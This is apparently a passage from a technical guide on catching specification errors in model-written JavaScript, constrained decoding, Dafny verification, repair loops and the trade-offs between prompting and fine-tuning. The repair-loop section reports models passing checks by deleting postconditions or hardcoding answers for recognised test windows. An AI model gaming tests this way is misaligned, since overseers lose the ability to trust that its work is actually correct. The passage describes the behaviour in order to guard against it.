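A program can read the two numbers directly, which avoids relying on a model to list the claims, an unreliable step. It can then check that the definition counts each of the 500 statuses from 100 to 599 exactly when the specification does. Checking both directions matters here too, because a definition that counts only status 500 includes nothing it shouldn't but misses the other 99 statuses in the range. Quantities that don't fit the template, such as growth since the previous window, need a template of their own or a person to check them.

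## How code departs from its specification and how to catch it

A function can depart from its specification even when the definition above it is precise. The table lists six kinds of departure, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

| Departure | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't parse | A parser |
| It uses an invented name | A list of the names that exist |
| It returns the wrong type or unit | One test with a known answer |
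| It misses an edge case | A test of that particular case |
| It passes the tests but breaks a stated constraint | An inspection of the code itself |
| It follows a specification that is wrong | Someone who knows what the result is for |

### Errors that scripts and tests can find

A parser can reject malformed code without any information about the task. Models rarely make syntax errors in JavaScript, but they often do in languages with little public code, where examples in the prompt help by showing the syntax. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and PaLM-2 on writing short programs in Dafny, a language that comes with a tool for proving code correct. When GPT-4 was given a plain request, 51 of its 73 failed programs had parse errors, compared with 16 of 61 when the prompt included five worked examples. Fine-tuning also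 teaches syntax, since every bracket and keyword in the training outputs contributes to the loss.

An invented name is harder to find, because in JavaScript it causes an error only when the program reaches that line. This version works until a window is empty:

```
function errorRate(window) {
  const total = count([100, 599], window);
  if (total === 0) return noData(window);
  return count([500, 599], window) / total;
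}
```

The library has no function called `noData`. A script can find the mistake without running the code by comparing every name the function uses with the names that exist.

With few-shot prompting, a model tends to reuse the names in the prompt and to invent one when the request needs something the prompt doesn't cover. With examples in the prompt, PaLM-2 made far fewer parse errors in Dafny, but 66 of its 124 failed programs contained names or types that Dafny couldn't resolve. Misu and colleagues found that the model had assumed that basic library functions existed. Fine-tuning makes the names in the training file more probable, so the remaining errors are more likely to involve a real function in the wrong place. If the team renames `count`, a fine-tuned model may keep writing the old name until the team retrains it.

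The next version returns the wrong type:

```
function errorRate(window) {
  const total = count([100, 599], window);
  return total === 0 ? null
    : (count([500, 599], window) / total).toFixed(2);
}
```

`toFixed(2)` rounds a number to two decimal places and returns it as text. For 10 errors in 200 requests, it returns "0.05", which JavaScript's loose comparison `==` treats as equal to the number 0.05, so a test has to use the strict comparison `===` to tell them apart. A test with one error in 1,000 requests also exposes the rounding, because the function returns "0.00" instead of 0.001. The rule against calling anything except `count` would also exclude this version, but not one that turns the number into text without a function call.

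Even a few examples should prevent most errors of this kind, since every rate function in the prompt shows the same type and scale. Fine-tuning should make the house convention the default, which is a disadvantage if a later request needs a percentage. These are expectations, because the comparisons on specialised code didn't count wrong types and units separately.

Missing edge cases can survive a fairly good set of tests:

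```
function errorRate(window) {
  const total = count([100, 599], window);
  return count([500, 599], window) / total || null;
}
```

The operator `||` replaces NaN with null, so the function handles an empty window correctly, but it also replaces zero with null. If a window has 200 requests and no server errors, the function returns null instead of 0. None of the team's original checks requires such a window, so the team needs to add one that does.

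Examples alone are an unreliable way to teach a model an edge case. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five models short program descriptions that left one rule open, such as whether to include values equal to a threshold. Each prompt included three input-output examples that showed which rule applied. A second prompt had the same description and inputs, but its outputs followed the other rule. A model succeeded on a pair of prompts only if it wrote the right program for both.

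Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 65.8% of the 120 pairs, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B each succeeded on 11.1%. Even when given examples, the models often kept the interpretation they favoured without them. When the prompt stated the rule in words, Qwen3.8-27B followed it every time. The team should therefore write "return 0 if requests completed but none failed" in the specification. If the team fine-tunes a model, some of the training outputs should also depend on that rule.

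### Errors that pass the tests

Suppose that each test window is an object containing a list of its completed requests. This function then returns the right value for every window:

```
function errorRate(window) {
  const done = window.requests;
  const failed = done.filter(r => r.status >= 500);
  return done.length ? failed.length / done.length : null;
}
```

Code that calls `filter` on the requests directly breaks the rule to call only `count`, and it will stop working if the library changes how it stores requests. A script that rejects every call except `count` catches this, but a search for invented names doesn't, because `filter` is a real JavaScript function. The team can also pass the function a plain label such as "window A" and test it with a version of `count` that looks up what each label stands for, so that code that tries to read the requests directly fails.

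Filtering a list is so common in JavaScript that a model may still do it when the prompt states this constraint and shows it in every example. Fine-tuning on functions that use only `count` should make this less likely, at least for requests like those in the training file.

Constraints in ordinary language leave room for interpretation. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) found that when models broke a written rule, they did so by applying their own interpretation of what it covered. In one case, a recorded decision required the program to preserve the input's numeric type and return 29.75, but one of 12 rules called for rejecting invalid input. The model treated a decimal number as an invalid type and rejected it. Removing that rule restored the correct result. Rerunning a test stored with the earlier decision exposed the conflict, which is a good reason to rerun all old tests whenever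 a team adds a rule.

A specification can also be clear, consistent and wrong. Suppose a window contains 1,000 completed requests, of which 900 are automated health checks that always succeed. If 50 of the 100 customer requests fail, a function that follows the specification returns 0.05, even though half of the customer requests failed. Prompting and fine-tuning will both reproduce this mistake. Someone who remembers a past outage could catch it by checking whether the function's value for that day makes sense.

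A model probably won't warn the team when a specification is faulty. According to *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), code models could not reliably tell clear task descriptions from unclear ones and wrote code for both. For instance, when the word "triangular" was missing from a task about a triangular shape, the model assumed the function would receive the area of the base as an input, which made the function useless.

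Generating several programs from one description can reveal ambiguity. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that picks one program and contrasts its behaviour with that of the others. A model then rewrites the description so that only the chosen behaviour fits. The monitoring team could generate five functions, run them on the same windows and investigate any differences in their output. This wouldn't reveal the problem with health checks, because all five functions would follow the same clear but mistaken rule.

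### When the examples and the specification disagree

Suppose the specification asks for a fraction, but two old examples in the prompt return a percentage. Recent studies show that models differ widely in whether they follow the specification or the examples.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, created 67 pairs of conflicting behaviours from Python tasks. Each prompt contained documentation for one behaviour and tests for the other, and they swapped the roles to balance the comparison. Gemma-3-4B followed the tests in 16.5% of cases and GPT-4.1-nano in 17.4%, while Kimi K3 followed them in 94.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 97.1%. The strongest models generally favoured tests, although the preference didn't rise steadily with ability.

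The results were different in mathematics, where models had to apply one of two conflicting functions to a new input. They followed a description in words over input-output examples 77.8% of the time, and a formula over examples 93.0% of the time. Within each model family, the more capable versions followed the examples more often. Mathematics may differ from code because code has to pass its tests, whereas an example of a mathematical function only illustrates it.

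Liang and colleagues also found that wrong examples can hurt stronger models more. On one collection of Python tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.9% without examples, 79.5% with correct ones and 47.4% when the expected outputs were wrong. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 60.4%, 69.3% and 60.8% in the same three conditions, so wrong examples left it about as accurate as it was without any.

Some prompts present examples as earlier turns in a conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction, then inserted one to 50 answers that broke it. One task told the model to write JavaScript after a series of answers in Python. On this and other tasks that needed a full answer, models followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, ranging from 4% for Hermes-4 70B to 70% for Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of the 13 had fallen to 50% or below by the sixth contrary answer.

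Reasoning raised the average for GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% and for Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. But Hermes sometimes reasoned correctly about the conflict and then followed the earlier answers anyway.

The team can't count on the model to point out a contradiction. When Wang and colleagues let models answer "uncertain", DeepSeek-V4 did so in about 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. It is safer to run every example through the specification's checks before using it. To learn which source a model follows, the team can add one deliberately wrong example to a trial prompt.

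In fine-tuning, the training outputs can conflict with the specification in their inputs. These studies didn't test that case, but training makes the outputs more probable whether or not they follow the specification. If enough outputs return percentages when the specification asks for fractions, the model can learn to ignore that instruction.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing anything that breaks a given grammar or schema. It works during generation:

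1. Software converts the grammar into a set of rules for which tokens may follow any partial output.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
3. The software masks the tokens that would break the grammar, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and returns to step 2.

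Suppose the grammar permits only calls to `count` with a range between 100 and 599. After `count([`, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 400, 0.3 to 500 and 0.1 to `window`. Masking removes `window`, and the other two probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. The output will parse, but 400, which starts the wrong status range, is still twice as likely as 500, which starts the right one.

The guarantee therefore covers only what the grammar expresses, and only if the model finishes before it reaches its length limit. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the commercial structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supported only part of JSON Schema, a common standard for specifying the fields of an output. With a 369-field schema for company filings, none of the outputs was valid.

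#### Does masking reduce accuracy?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately inside a JSON schema than in free text. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, side largely with the second view. They blame differences in the prompts and output formats, and give a short proof that masking itself does no harm under certain conditions. If Z₁ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step of the correct answer, Z₂ the total at the second step, and so on, then:

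```
P_masked(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ)
```

Every Z is at most 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer and that the model has already written the same reasoning with or without the mask. It also counts an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format.

The experiments used open-weight models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of four names. When Qwen3.5-4B reasoned freely and a second step put its answer into JSON, it scored 87.7% without masking and 88.8% with masking. When it had to reason inside a JSON field, it scored 71.6%. Qwen3-8B did better reasoning inside JSON (78.4%) than reasoning freely first (73.5%). The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from also ruling out impossible answers, such as those without exactly four letters.

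*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy from masking. It measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking changed accuracy by between +5.7 and −3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't contradict the proof if the mask also changed the models' reasoning, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

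Masking can push a model onto an unlikely path. Suppose the model is about to write `countErrors` as the tokens `count` and `Errors`. The grammar allows the first token but not the second, and forces an opening bracket instead. The model must then continue a call that it had given little probability. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by letting the model write a free draft before the constrained output. On school-level mathematics problems in strict JSON, the draft raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 49.4% to 73.9%.

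Large models can lose accuracy too. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding cut the accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. Another model failed every task in plain JSON but reached 75% with constrained decoding.

The monitoring team should let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the definition and function. Nguyen and colleagues found that switching to constrained output after free reasoning added fewer than 15 tokens. They also note, citing the benchmark JSONSchemaBench (Geng and colleagues, 2025), that masking takes more computing time as the constraints become more complex. If examples or fine-tuning have already taught the model the format, the allowed tokens have nearly all the probability, so the mask changes little and mainly guards against the occasional malformed output.

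### Proving that code meets its specification

Tests check a limited number of inputs. In Dafny, a programmer can instead write postconditions, statements that must be true of every result, and a verifier tries to prove them for all permitted inputs.

Misu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 178 short programming problems, with five attempts at each, using three prompts. The first contained only a description of the problem. The second added the method's signature and three tests. The third contained five retrieved examples with step-by-step reasoning that led from the signature to the postconditions and then to the code. The table counts the problems on which at least one attempt succeeded. For the last column, two of the researchers judged whether the postconditions fully captured the task.

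| Prompt | Verifier accepted | Had any postconditions | Had adequate postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 | 56 | 34 (19%) |
| Signature and tests | 95 | 30 | 18 (10%) |
| Examples with reasoning | 114 | 114 | 103 (58%) |

The verifier accepted almost as many programs with the first prompt as with the third. But 48 of the 104 programs it accepted with the first prompt had no postconditions, which left it very little to prove. The examples helped mostly by getting GPT-4 to write proper specifications. Misu and colleagues think the tests in the second prompt distracted it from this. The third prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. The researchers spent about 220 hours writing the 50 examples used for retrieval.

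Later results are much better, but many concern easier parts of the task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny problems, 44% of those in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% of those in Lean. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the reported success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These models didn't have to work out the postconditions from a description, the step where GPT-4 had failed most often.

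Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, also worked with existing programs. Their system raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate on a benchmark of such proofs from 70% to 86%. They then fine-tuned Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on proof attempts by larger models, and these reached 68% and 70%. Small models can evidently learn to prove a given program correct from training data, but deciding what the program should do takes a different ability. The programs are also often short, averaging 19 lines in earlier textbook-style Dafny benchmarks, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026).

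A formal specification isn't always a better prompt. In *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 77.4% of problems from a formal specification alone and 84.5% when it also had a description in words. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% with only the description and 80.6% with both. The monitoring team can keep formal rules for checking the code and give the model a description in words.

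Verified code can still fail to do what was intended because the proof covers only what the postconditions state. For the error rate, someone might write "the result is null or a number from 0 to 1". A function that returns the client error rate satisfies that condition, and so does one that always returns null. A detailed postcondition can also be wrong. When GPT-4 was asked for the median of two sorted lists of equal length, it misread the task and wrote a postcondition that, for lists with an odd number of items, required the middle item of the first list. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, that gives 2 instead of 6.5, yet the verifier accepted the program.

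A proof about the monitoring library would also depend on an accurate description of `count`. If `count` is described as including both ends of the range but actually excludes the upper one, the proof will be valid, but the error rate will still miss every request with status 599.

### Returning errors to the model

In a repair loop, a program runs the checks on a generated function and sends any failure back to the model, which writes a new version. The loop ends when all the checks pass or after a fixed number of attempts. A useful failure message gives the input, the expected result and the actual result, for example "200 requests, no server errors: expected 0, got null".

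The repair loops described earlier vary considerably in how much they help. The one in DSL-Bench added only 3.8 percentage points when used alone, while the one that checked terms against an ontology could remove nearly all of a model's failures. A lookup can identify which term is missing, but a failed test shows only that something in the function is wrong.

Some of a repair loop's benefit comes simply from trying again. Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 no error feedback, yet the share of problems on which the verifier accepted a program rose from 48.3% with one attempt to 64.0% with five when the prompt included examples. With the plain description, it rose from 32.6% to 58.4%. A team that allows four repairs should compare the result with five independent attempts that go through the same checks, since both use five generations.

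A repair loop can also make a correct function worse if one of the tests is wrong. *BeSpec* (2026) argues that a model should clarify the specification before writing code rather than rely on repairs afterwards. If the model has taken "error rate" to mean client errors, the message "expected 0.05, got 0.1" may lead it to divide by two. Quoting the rule about statuses 500 to 599 in the message makes the right correction more likely.

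The model may also pass the checks without fixing the fault, for example by deleting a postcondition or returning 0.05 whenever it recognises the test window. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. DafnyPro guards against one form of this by stopping the model from changing the program while it works on the proof. The monitoring team should likewise keep its tests and specification in files that the model can't edit.

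Repair fits easily into few-shot prompting because the error message becomes part of the next prompt. A fine-tuned model that has seen only requests and finished functions may handle error messages poorly. The team could add some faulty functions to the training file, with their error messages and corrected versions, or send failures to a general model.

Whichever model makes the repairs, the team should keep some tests out of the repair loop for a final check, and it probably loses little by holding back its best ones. Liang and colleagues compared prompts containing three tests that caught 92.3% of a set of mostly planted bugs with prompts containing three that caught 62.0%. The better tests changed the five models' success rates by between −0.6 and +1.1 percentage points, although the data can't rule out a benefit of a few points.

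## Choosing between the two methods, and combining them

Changing a prompt takes minutes and affects only the requests that use it. Fine-tuning requires a training file, several runs to find good settings, tests for forgetting, and a service or server to host the model. The monitoring team should therefore improve its prompt first and fine-tune only if its own tests justify it.

### A decision procedure

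1. Write the checks. Besides correctness, set limits for response time and cost per request, since these are often the real reasons to fine-tune. Keep the held-out test set for the end.

2. Give a current strong model the specification alone. The result shows whether the task needs examples at all, and it is worth running a cheaper model too, in case that one already passes.

3. Add examples, starting with the rules that the model broke in step 2. Run the same inputs with and without them, because examples can also do harm, as they did in the Java tests.

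4. Add retrieval and automatic checks. Retrieval helps when the library has too many functions to describe in every prompt. A schema, a script that finds invented names and a repair loop can remove faults that examples don't reliably prevent.

5. Sort the remaining failures by cause. Fine-tune only if training could plausibly fix most of them.

| What still goes wrong | What to try |
|---|---|
| The output breaks a rule that the specification doesn't state | State the rule |
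| Colleagues disagree about the right answer | Settle the specification |
| The output needs a fact that the prompt doesn't contain | Add the fact or retrieve it |
| The output keeps breaking a format that the prompt states and shows | A schema, then fine-tuning |
| The code has syntax errors in a language the model barely knows | Documentation and a grammar, then fine-tuning |
| The output is right but too slow or too expensive | A smaller model with the same prompt, then fine-tuning that model |

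Suppose the best prompt fails on 6 of 40 development inputs. If four of the six outputs leave out a condition that the specification never mentions, adding one sentence to the specification will probably help more than a training run. If all six fail to follow a layout that the prompt states and shows in five examples, training is a reasonable next step.

DSPy is an open-source framework for tuning programs that call language models. Its *Optimizers* guide similarly recommends changing the instructions if the wording is wrong, the examples if the model needs to be shown the format and style, and the parameters if the model itself is the limit.

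### When to fine-tune earlier

The procedure assumes the team can send requests to a strong commercial model. Some teams can't because their designs or logs are confidential, so they have to run a smaller model themselves. Small models can gain a lot from training, as the Verilog comparison showed at 7 billion parameters.

Response time can also determine which method to use. Microsoft's fine-tuned model was about ten times as fast as the prompted GPT-4. If colleagues need the answer while they type, no prompt can make up for a difference that large, although a small current model with a short prompt might be fast enough.

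Fine-tuning is the better choice when the output format rarely changes and the volume is high, because the cost of one training run is spread over many requests. It suits a hardware language that changes every few years better than an in-house library that gains a function every month. It also suits unfamiliar notation, since prompting was more sensitive to rare tokens than fine-tuning was in the grammar experiments.

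A team facing several of these situations at once should fine-tune a model early, while it works on the prompt. The team will probably need more than 20 examples, because the successful models in these comparisons learned from hundreds or thousands.

### What the examples cost

Suppose the team's functions have grown, and each worked example now takes 520 tokens, with 20 for the request and 500 for the reasoning, definition and function. Twenty examples add 10,400 input tokens to every prompt. The specification adds another 380, and the new request and its output are as long as those in the examples.

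Fine-tuning saves money once the team has made more than n requests:

```
n = F / (c_prompt − c_tuned)
```

F is the fixed cost of fine-tuning, c_prompt is the cost of one request with the examples in the prompt, and c_tuned is the cost of one request to the fine-tuned model. If c_tuned is larger than c_prompt, fine-tuning never saves enough to cover F.

The next table uses prices from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Prompt caching makes it much cheaper to reuse the unchanging part of the prompt. The cached rows assume 200 requests a day, all within 12 hours of a single write to the cache.

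| Model | Examples in the prompt | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20, not cached | $13.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20, cached | $3.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20, not cached | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20, cached | $0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | None | $7.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | None | $1.92 |

Training GPT-4.1 mini for ten passes over 20 records of 900 tokens each uses 180,000 tokens and costs $0.90. The team's time costs far more. Two days of preparing data, comparing settings and testing cost $1,600 at $100 an hour. Compared with GPT-6.1 Terra, the fine-tuned model pays for itself after about 141,000 requests without caching, or 1.26 million with it. At 200 requests per working day and 250 working days a year, that takes just under 3 years without caching and about 25 years with it.

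GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the table, costs less with all 20 examples than either fine-tuned model costs without any. If it passes the team's checks, cost is no reason to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models.

These figures leave out built-in reasoning. If GPT-6.1 Terra wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, billed as output, 1,000 requests would cost another $5, and the break-even point with caching would fall to about 255,000 requests. Once the examples are cached, the length of the output can affect the cost more than the number of examples.

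Caching changes the result just as much for expensive models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The 20 examples cost 8.3 cents per request without caching and 0.2 cents when read from the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* explains that writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, so a five-minute cache pays off after one reuse and a one-hour cache after two. A team that sends a few requests a day will gain nothing from caching.

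A team that runs its own model pays for the server whether or not anyone uses it. If the server costs $1,000 a month, the team needs about 313,000 requests a month before running its own model is cheaper than using GPT-6.1 Terra with caching.

### Where fine-tuning is available, and what retirement costs

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is already closed to new customers and will close to the rest on January 6, 2027. On July 2, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It lists training prices for only two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

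Anthropic's own price list contains no fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models, and a team can also train a small one with free software on hardware it owns or rents. Before relying on a hosted service, a team should find out whether it can download the trained parameters and how much notice it will get before the provider retires the base model.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires their base models. On April 22, 2026, it announced that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano would shut down on October 23. It recommends newer base models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, as replacements, but its price list has no training price for them. A customer who wants another fine-tuned model has to train one of the two remaining models before January or move to another service. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the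 fine-tuning API and platform*, one user asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

The user keeps the examples and the checks but loses the trained parameters. Replacing them requires another training run, a new search for the learning rate and number of passes, and new tests for forgetting. The old settings may not carry over, since the best number of passes differed widely between models in the grammar experiments.

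Providers also retire models that a team only prompts. OpenAI will remove several versions of GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026. Moving a prompt to another model is much less work than replacing a fine-tuned model, because the team can rerun its checks the same day and fix whatever breaks. The team should keep both the prompt and the checks in its own files, because OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation platform and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on November 30.

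### Letting a program improve the prompt

Prompt optimisation automates the revisions in steps 2 and 3 of the procedure. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe an optimiser that learns from written feedback as well as scores:

1. It runs the current prompt on a few training inputs and collects the outputs, scores and any messages, such as compiler errors.
2. A language model reads these and rewrites the instructions.
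3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same inputs, the program tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. The program picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation input.

Step 4 matters because a prompt with a mediocre average score may contain the only rule that solves a difficult case. On four tasks, always revising the prompt with the highest average raised the mean score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's selection method raised it by 12.4.

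Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GRPO did better only on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. It used 24,000 scored attempts per task, while GEPA used at most 7,051. Because GRPO learns from scores, these results don't show how GEPA compares with fine-tuning on hand-written outputs.

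One of their smaller experiments is closer to writing code for an unfamiliar library. GPT-4o wrote code for a new AMD processor and was scored on how fully the code used the chip's vector units. It averaged 4.3% with up to ten rounds of error messages. Retrieving passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.3%, and GEPA, which looked up manual sections in response to compiler errors, reached 30.5%. But GEPA worked on the same tasks used for scoring, so the 30.5% is weak evidence of how well it would do on new tasks.

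The optimised prompts also carried over to another model. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 with the original prompts, 62.0 with prompts GEPA had optimised for Qwen3-8B, and 65.2 with prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. This suggests that a team whose model is about to be discontinued could keep some of the benefit of its optimised prompts when it switches to another.

With 20 examples, the monitoring team could use ten for feedback and ten to choose between prompts. A prompt could win by luck on only ten examples, so someone should read the winning prompt and delete any rule that fits only one example.

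A program can also rewrite a single request after it fails. In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) tried this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Appending the failure message to the prompt repaired up to 7.9% of the failed solutions. Having a model rewrite the problem description using that message repaired up to 19.5%. A second stage, which applied general rewriting rules such as replacing mathematical symbols with words, raised the total to as much as 30%. If a rewritten sentence repeatedly helps the monitoring team, it probably belongs in the specification, once a person has confirmed that it means the same as the original.

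### Training with examples in the prompt

A team can put worked examples in the inputs of its training file and keep including examples in its prompts after training. The model then learns the task and also practises using examples, so the team can teach it a new function by adding an example to the prompt. Microsoft's fine-tuned Mistral worked this way.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, found that the result depends on how the team picks the examples in each training input. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. Each language had 50,000 training pairs and two test sets, one general and one from a specialised field such as medicine or law, which makes 32 configurations. They compared four kinds of training input:

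- no examples
- up to five examples picked at random
- up to five examples, the most similar to the sentence being translated
- a mixture, which they call contrastive

In the mixture, half the inputs had random examples, a quarter had the most similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example with random others. In a tenth of the inputs with only random or only similar examples, a paraphrase of the sentence, paired with its correct translation, replaced one example.

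Every test prompt contained five examples, ranging from unrelated sentences to a near-copy of the one to translate. Models trained with random examples barely benefited from similar ones in almost all 32 configurations. When a very similar example was available, they did worse than models trained without any examples. Models trained with similar examples improved as similarity rose, but did worst when nothing in the prompt was close. The mixture was among the best methods across the range.

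The models trained with similar examples sometimes copied from the prompt instead of translating. When asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, one model returned the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", the first example in its prompt. The model trained on the mixture translated the sentence.

Malu and colleagues tracked this during training with three measurements. They compared outputs with random examples and with none, to see how much the model relied on its parameters. They added a paraphrase of the test sentence to see whether the model would use it. They also shuffled the translations among the examples, so that if the model returned one of the unrelated translations, it must have copied it without regard to its source sentence. Training with random examples steadily weakened the model's use of the paraphrase. Training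 with similar examples taught the model less of the task itself and led to more copying. The shuffled prompts were deliberately unnatural, so this test doesn't measure how often copying would happen in practice.

The results also held in part for code. On BIRD database queries covering 11 databases, the mixture scored highest at every level of similarity. Training with similar examples did no harm at low similarity, because the collection was small and the "most similar" examples often weren't very similar. A set of 20 examples would also often lack close matches.

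Contrast within a single prompt may matter less than the paper's title suggests. When Malu and colleagues left out the paraphrases, their mixture did no better than alternating between random and similar examples. The paraphrases clearly helped at high similarity. The study didn't test prompts with more than five examples, tasks that need long reasoning, or whether the methods still differ with equal computation.

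The monitoring team can apply the main finding with little effort by choosing the examples that accompany each training record at random half the time and by similarity the other half. It should never include the record's own output among those examples.

### Expanding a small set with a stronger model

A stronger model can turn 20 examples into several hundred by rewording requests, as in Microsoft's customer experiment, or by writing out what follows from the originals. Rewording alone adds no new functions. For database queries, Malu and colleagues had a model first change a constant in a correct query and then write a matching question. The monitoring team could replace the range 400 to 499 with 404 in a correct function and have a model write the new request and definition. A script can make the replacement, so the new function is correct by construction and only the request and definition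 need checking.

Adding more variants of training examples doesn't always help. When Malu and colleagues added a paraphrase of every training example and always put the most similar examples in the input, accuracy dropped sharply on sentences without a close match. Because the input always contained a near-copy during training, the model could do well without learning the task. If the team combines the two methods, it should leave variants of a record out of most of that record's prompts.

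### Training a model to work without its prompt

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The version with the prompt is the teacher, and the version without it is the student. The simplest procedure uses ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Write the best prompt possible, with all 20 examples.
2. Generate outputs for several hundred new requests.
3. Keep those that pass the checks.
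4. Train on them with the examples removed from the input.

The team needs new requests for this but no more hand-written outputs, and the later requests are 10,400 tokens shorter. The team should keep the specification in the input. If it removes the specification too, the model has to memorise every rule, and any change to a rule will require more training.

This procedure has a weakness that *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, so it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student write the outputs instead and uses the teacher to correct each token. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, which in simplified notation is:

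```
loss = average over t of
  Σ_v p_student(v | x, y_<t) × log( p_student(v | x, y_<t)
                                  / p_teacher(v | c, x, y_<t) )
```

Here x is the request, c is the prompt given only to the teacher, y_<t is the student's output so far, and v is each possible next token. If the output so far is `count([`, the teacher, with the examples, might give 500 a probability of 0.9 and 400 a probability of 0.1, while the student, without them, gives 0.3 and 0.7. The loss at this token is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) = 1.03. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04.

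Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that this method was more accurate than the alternatives they tested on mathematics, text games and specialised tasks, and that it better preserved abilities outside the training data. A smaller model could also learn from a larger one. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it suits open-weight models best. The teacher's errors carry over in both versions, so the checks on its outputs are essential.

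*P^2O* (2026) combines prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning. It points out that a model trained on outputs it wrote with a helper prompt can become dependent on that prompt if the prompt stays in the input during training.

### Optimising the prompt and the parameters together

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) alternated between the two methods in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*. Their program ran a model on training questions and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. It put some of these in the prompt as examples and used others, with a plain prompt, to fine-tune the same model. They tested three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions that require searching Wikipedia, on GSM8K, and on identifying iris species from measurements.

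Combining prompt optimisation with fine-tuning scored highest in seven of the nine pairs of model and task, beating the best result from either method alone by 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the prompts. Mistral-7B's score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.2% to 33.8% with optimised prompts alone, to 22.9% with fine-tuning alone, and to 37.6% when prompts were optimised both before and after fine-tuning. Starting with fine-tuning worked badly, partly because the model got few answers right with a plain prompt, which left little to train on.

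In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with GRPO and newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The average score over three tasks was 66.3 with a plain chain-of-thought prompt, 70.0 with an optimised prompt, 71.2 with GRPO and 73.4 with an optimised prompt followed by GRPO. Optimising the prompt took an average of 1.4 hours on one H100 processor, while GRPO alone took 18.7 hours on two. Prompt optimisation alone therefore achieved more than half of the combined gain in about 4% of GRPO's processor time.

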